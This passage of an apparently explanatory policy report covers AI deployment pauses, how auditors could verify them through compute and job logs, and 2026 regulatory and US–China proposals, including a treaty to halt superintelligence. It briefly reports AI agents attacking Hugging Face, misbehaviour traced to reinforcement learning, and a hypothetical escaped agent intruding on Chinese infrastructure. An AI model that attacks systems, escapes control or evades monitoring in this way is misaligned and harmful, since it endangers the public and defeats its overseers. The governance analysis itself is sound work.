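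|---|---|---|
| The developer withdrew a public model | Customers lose access | None needed |
| Staff stopped using a model | Nothing | Access logs and a list of every running copy |
| The developer postponed a training run | Nothing | A dated plan lodged in advance; job logs matched to total chip use |
| Researchers observed a waiting period | Nothing | A log of every job that used the new model, with samples checked by an evaluator |

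A postponed training run is the hardest pause to verify because the delay can only be measured against a planned start date. A company could set an unrealistically early date and then announce that it had waited. Filing the plan with an auditor beforehand would make this harder, especially if the auditor checked the date against staffing and when the training data would be ready.

An auditor checking a pause needs to know what the developer's chips were doing. Electricity use would not show this, because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total over six weeks. If the job logs account for 95% of these, the missing 5% is still 1.8 × 10²⁵, enough to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, more than three times. That is probably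 too little to train a new frontier model, but it would be enough for many of the experiments needed to prepare for one.

Experiments that continue during a pause in pretraining may matter more than the date the training run starts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay. To establish whether development slowed, an auditor therefore has to check the computing power used for research as well as the start date.

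### What followed the incidents of 2026

Inquiries, promises and bills followed the year's incidents and pauses, but some had other causes. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI is a clear consequence, since it concerns the breach of Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers did not start as a response to the breach, since Axios reported that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

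Amodei also called for regulation before the Hugging Face attack. On 10 June, a month earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In a September essay, he added a demand to slow down. The first reason he gave was faster progress since the summer, although he also used the attack as a warning. The incidents probably strengthened his case rather than prompted it.

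The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to classify. Its timing suggests a response to the summer's events, but it also gave an administration opposed to regulation an alternative. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the companies voluntarily committed to internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei sees the accord as similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. He welcomed it but warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("The head of Anthropic proposes limits on model training").

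In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This is poor evidence of concern about misalignment, because the question combined AI safety with data centres, and disputes over data centres are often about electricity and land. Other developments relate more closely to misalignment. A new cross-party caucus in the House plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

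No bill had become law by the start of December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled until the new Congress meets in January. Trump could then veto any bill that Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the possible veto as a reason to pass lighter rules that both sides can accept.

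### Two proposals from 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed five principles for a law covering only the most advanced developers. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, summarises them.

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. **Mandatory tests.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
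3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company hosts them, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. **A waiting period.** The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends become compulsory for all frontier developers.
5. **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds that developers may pass only if their safeguards have improved enough.

The greatest change for deployment pauses would be the power over internal use, which current American state laws do not provide. The essay leaves out what would trigger this power and gives no values for the thresholds. Like most companies' own commitments, those thresholds depend on capability and not on misalignment.

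A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much narrower. It leaked in October, six weeks before the essay, according to Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, and a fault that a developer found before it caused harm almost certainly wouldn't have. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Diario TI, argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight whatever its essays propose. The company may have changed its mind, since soon after the leak one of its policy staff promised to revise the language on state law. Its support for an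 actual bill would be better evidence of its position than the draft or the essay.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

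OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words or word fragments. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and promises to publish its progress. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But it captures little of what a model learns from reinforcement learning, where developers found a source of the year's misbehaviour. The other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside it would therefore matter more for misalignment.

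The proposal is closer to a misalignment rule in another respect, because OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. A developer whose monitors no longer worked would have to stop even if it had found no fault, so it would gain less by not looking for one. However, OpenAI names no numerical threshold, deadline or enforcement body, and gives government no specific role.

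### Large firms and powerful regulators

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. As quoted by Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects companies with large legal departments to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

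The objection about newcomers has some merit even though the law would exempt small companies. If complying cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $26 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million. The smaller company would face this burden just as it tried to reach the frontier. A government could reduce the burden by paying for the tests and charging fees in proportion to revenue. Exempting a newcomer with an equally dangerous model would be harder to justify, because the harm from misalignment does not depend on the developer's size.

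An overpowerful regulator is a more serious danger, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Lifland doubts that the administrative process Amodei wants could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power to block models because he trusts companies even less to weigh profits against public safety. Licensed outside testers would take on some of the regulator's power, and having its orders expire unless independently confirmed would limit the power it keeps.

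Other critics worry that voluntary pauses make regulation less likely. If companies stop when they find a problem, legislators can conclude that the voluntary system works. A voluntary pause also lasts only as long as the company wants. Tech Trenches applies Amodei's own warning to Anthropic's voluntary waiting period: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

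A pause shows that a company can stop deployment, which weakens the claim that a legal requirement to pause would be unworkable. It also gives the company that paused a reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* notes that shared standards are meant to protect cautious developers from this disadvantage. Demand for legislation grew during the year's pauses, but the number of known incidents also grew, so the effect of the pauses can't be separated from that of the incidents.

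### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the talks would also cover how to test advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue begins") reported that the governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November.

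The channel is still mostly a plan. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the two sides have defined an "incident" and who will answer the calls. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out, the day before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, that public statements had not settled who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

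A working channel could matter a lot if an escaped agent broke into Chinese infrastructure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same Straits Times article, warns that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. But no one can use the channel to send a warning until someone knows whose agents are responsible, which OpenAI took nine days to learn in the Hugging Face case. A pause would then make the assurance more credible, because the American government could report that the developer had stopped the model and supply the addresses and credentials the agents had used.

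At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping asked for American cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected worldwide regulation, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) ("Xi asks for US cooperation to keep AI under human control"). Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

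### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

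The agreement would limit training by the total number of computing operations in a run.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, so deployment pauses would still be needed if one of those models turned out to be misaligned.

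To verify compliance, governments would first use sales records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblower reports to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

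The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations could achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete it in nine days. The chip limits would therefore fail unless research also slowed. Governments would verify the ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

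Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist. They reply that a private race could leave control of superintelligence to between one and ten people, and that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify the restrictions. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject decades of them. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

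### Would a detected case make agreement likelier?

Misalignment gives rival governments a better reason to cooperate than most other dangers from AI do, because neither gains from a model that it can't control. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, leaving little time to negotiate.

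The events of 2026 offer partial evidence of how an incident affects international cooperation. After hundreds of agents attacked an American company, the two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they did not agree to any limits. Other concerns, including trade and military rivalry, also led them to talk. A larger incident might lead to more cooperation, but it could also reduce cooperation if the victim mistook it for a deliberate attack or if a rival treated the fault as one company's mistake.

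An announcement alone would not persuade a suspicious government. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance that a fault found in an American model affects frontier models generally. Because an American warning could be a ploy to slow China down, they might consider it only twice as likely if the fault were general as if it were not. The warning would then raise their estimate to 18%. If Chinese researchers reproduced the fault in their own models, and that result were 20 times as likely with a general fault as without one, the estimate would rise from 10% to 69%.

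Each side would also need proof that the other had stopped. American officials would want to know where China's chips are and what they are being used for, including any in secret data centres. Chinese officials would want the same access to American companies, and some assurance that a pause would not simply preserve the American lead. Amodei's plan makes that assurance hard to give, because he wants to coordinate with China on safety while tightening controls on chip exports. Sharing a test for a particular fault would require much less of either country than opening its data centres, and it would let each check the other's warning on its own models.
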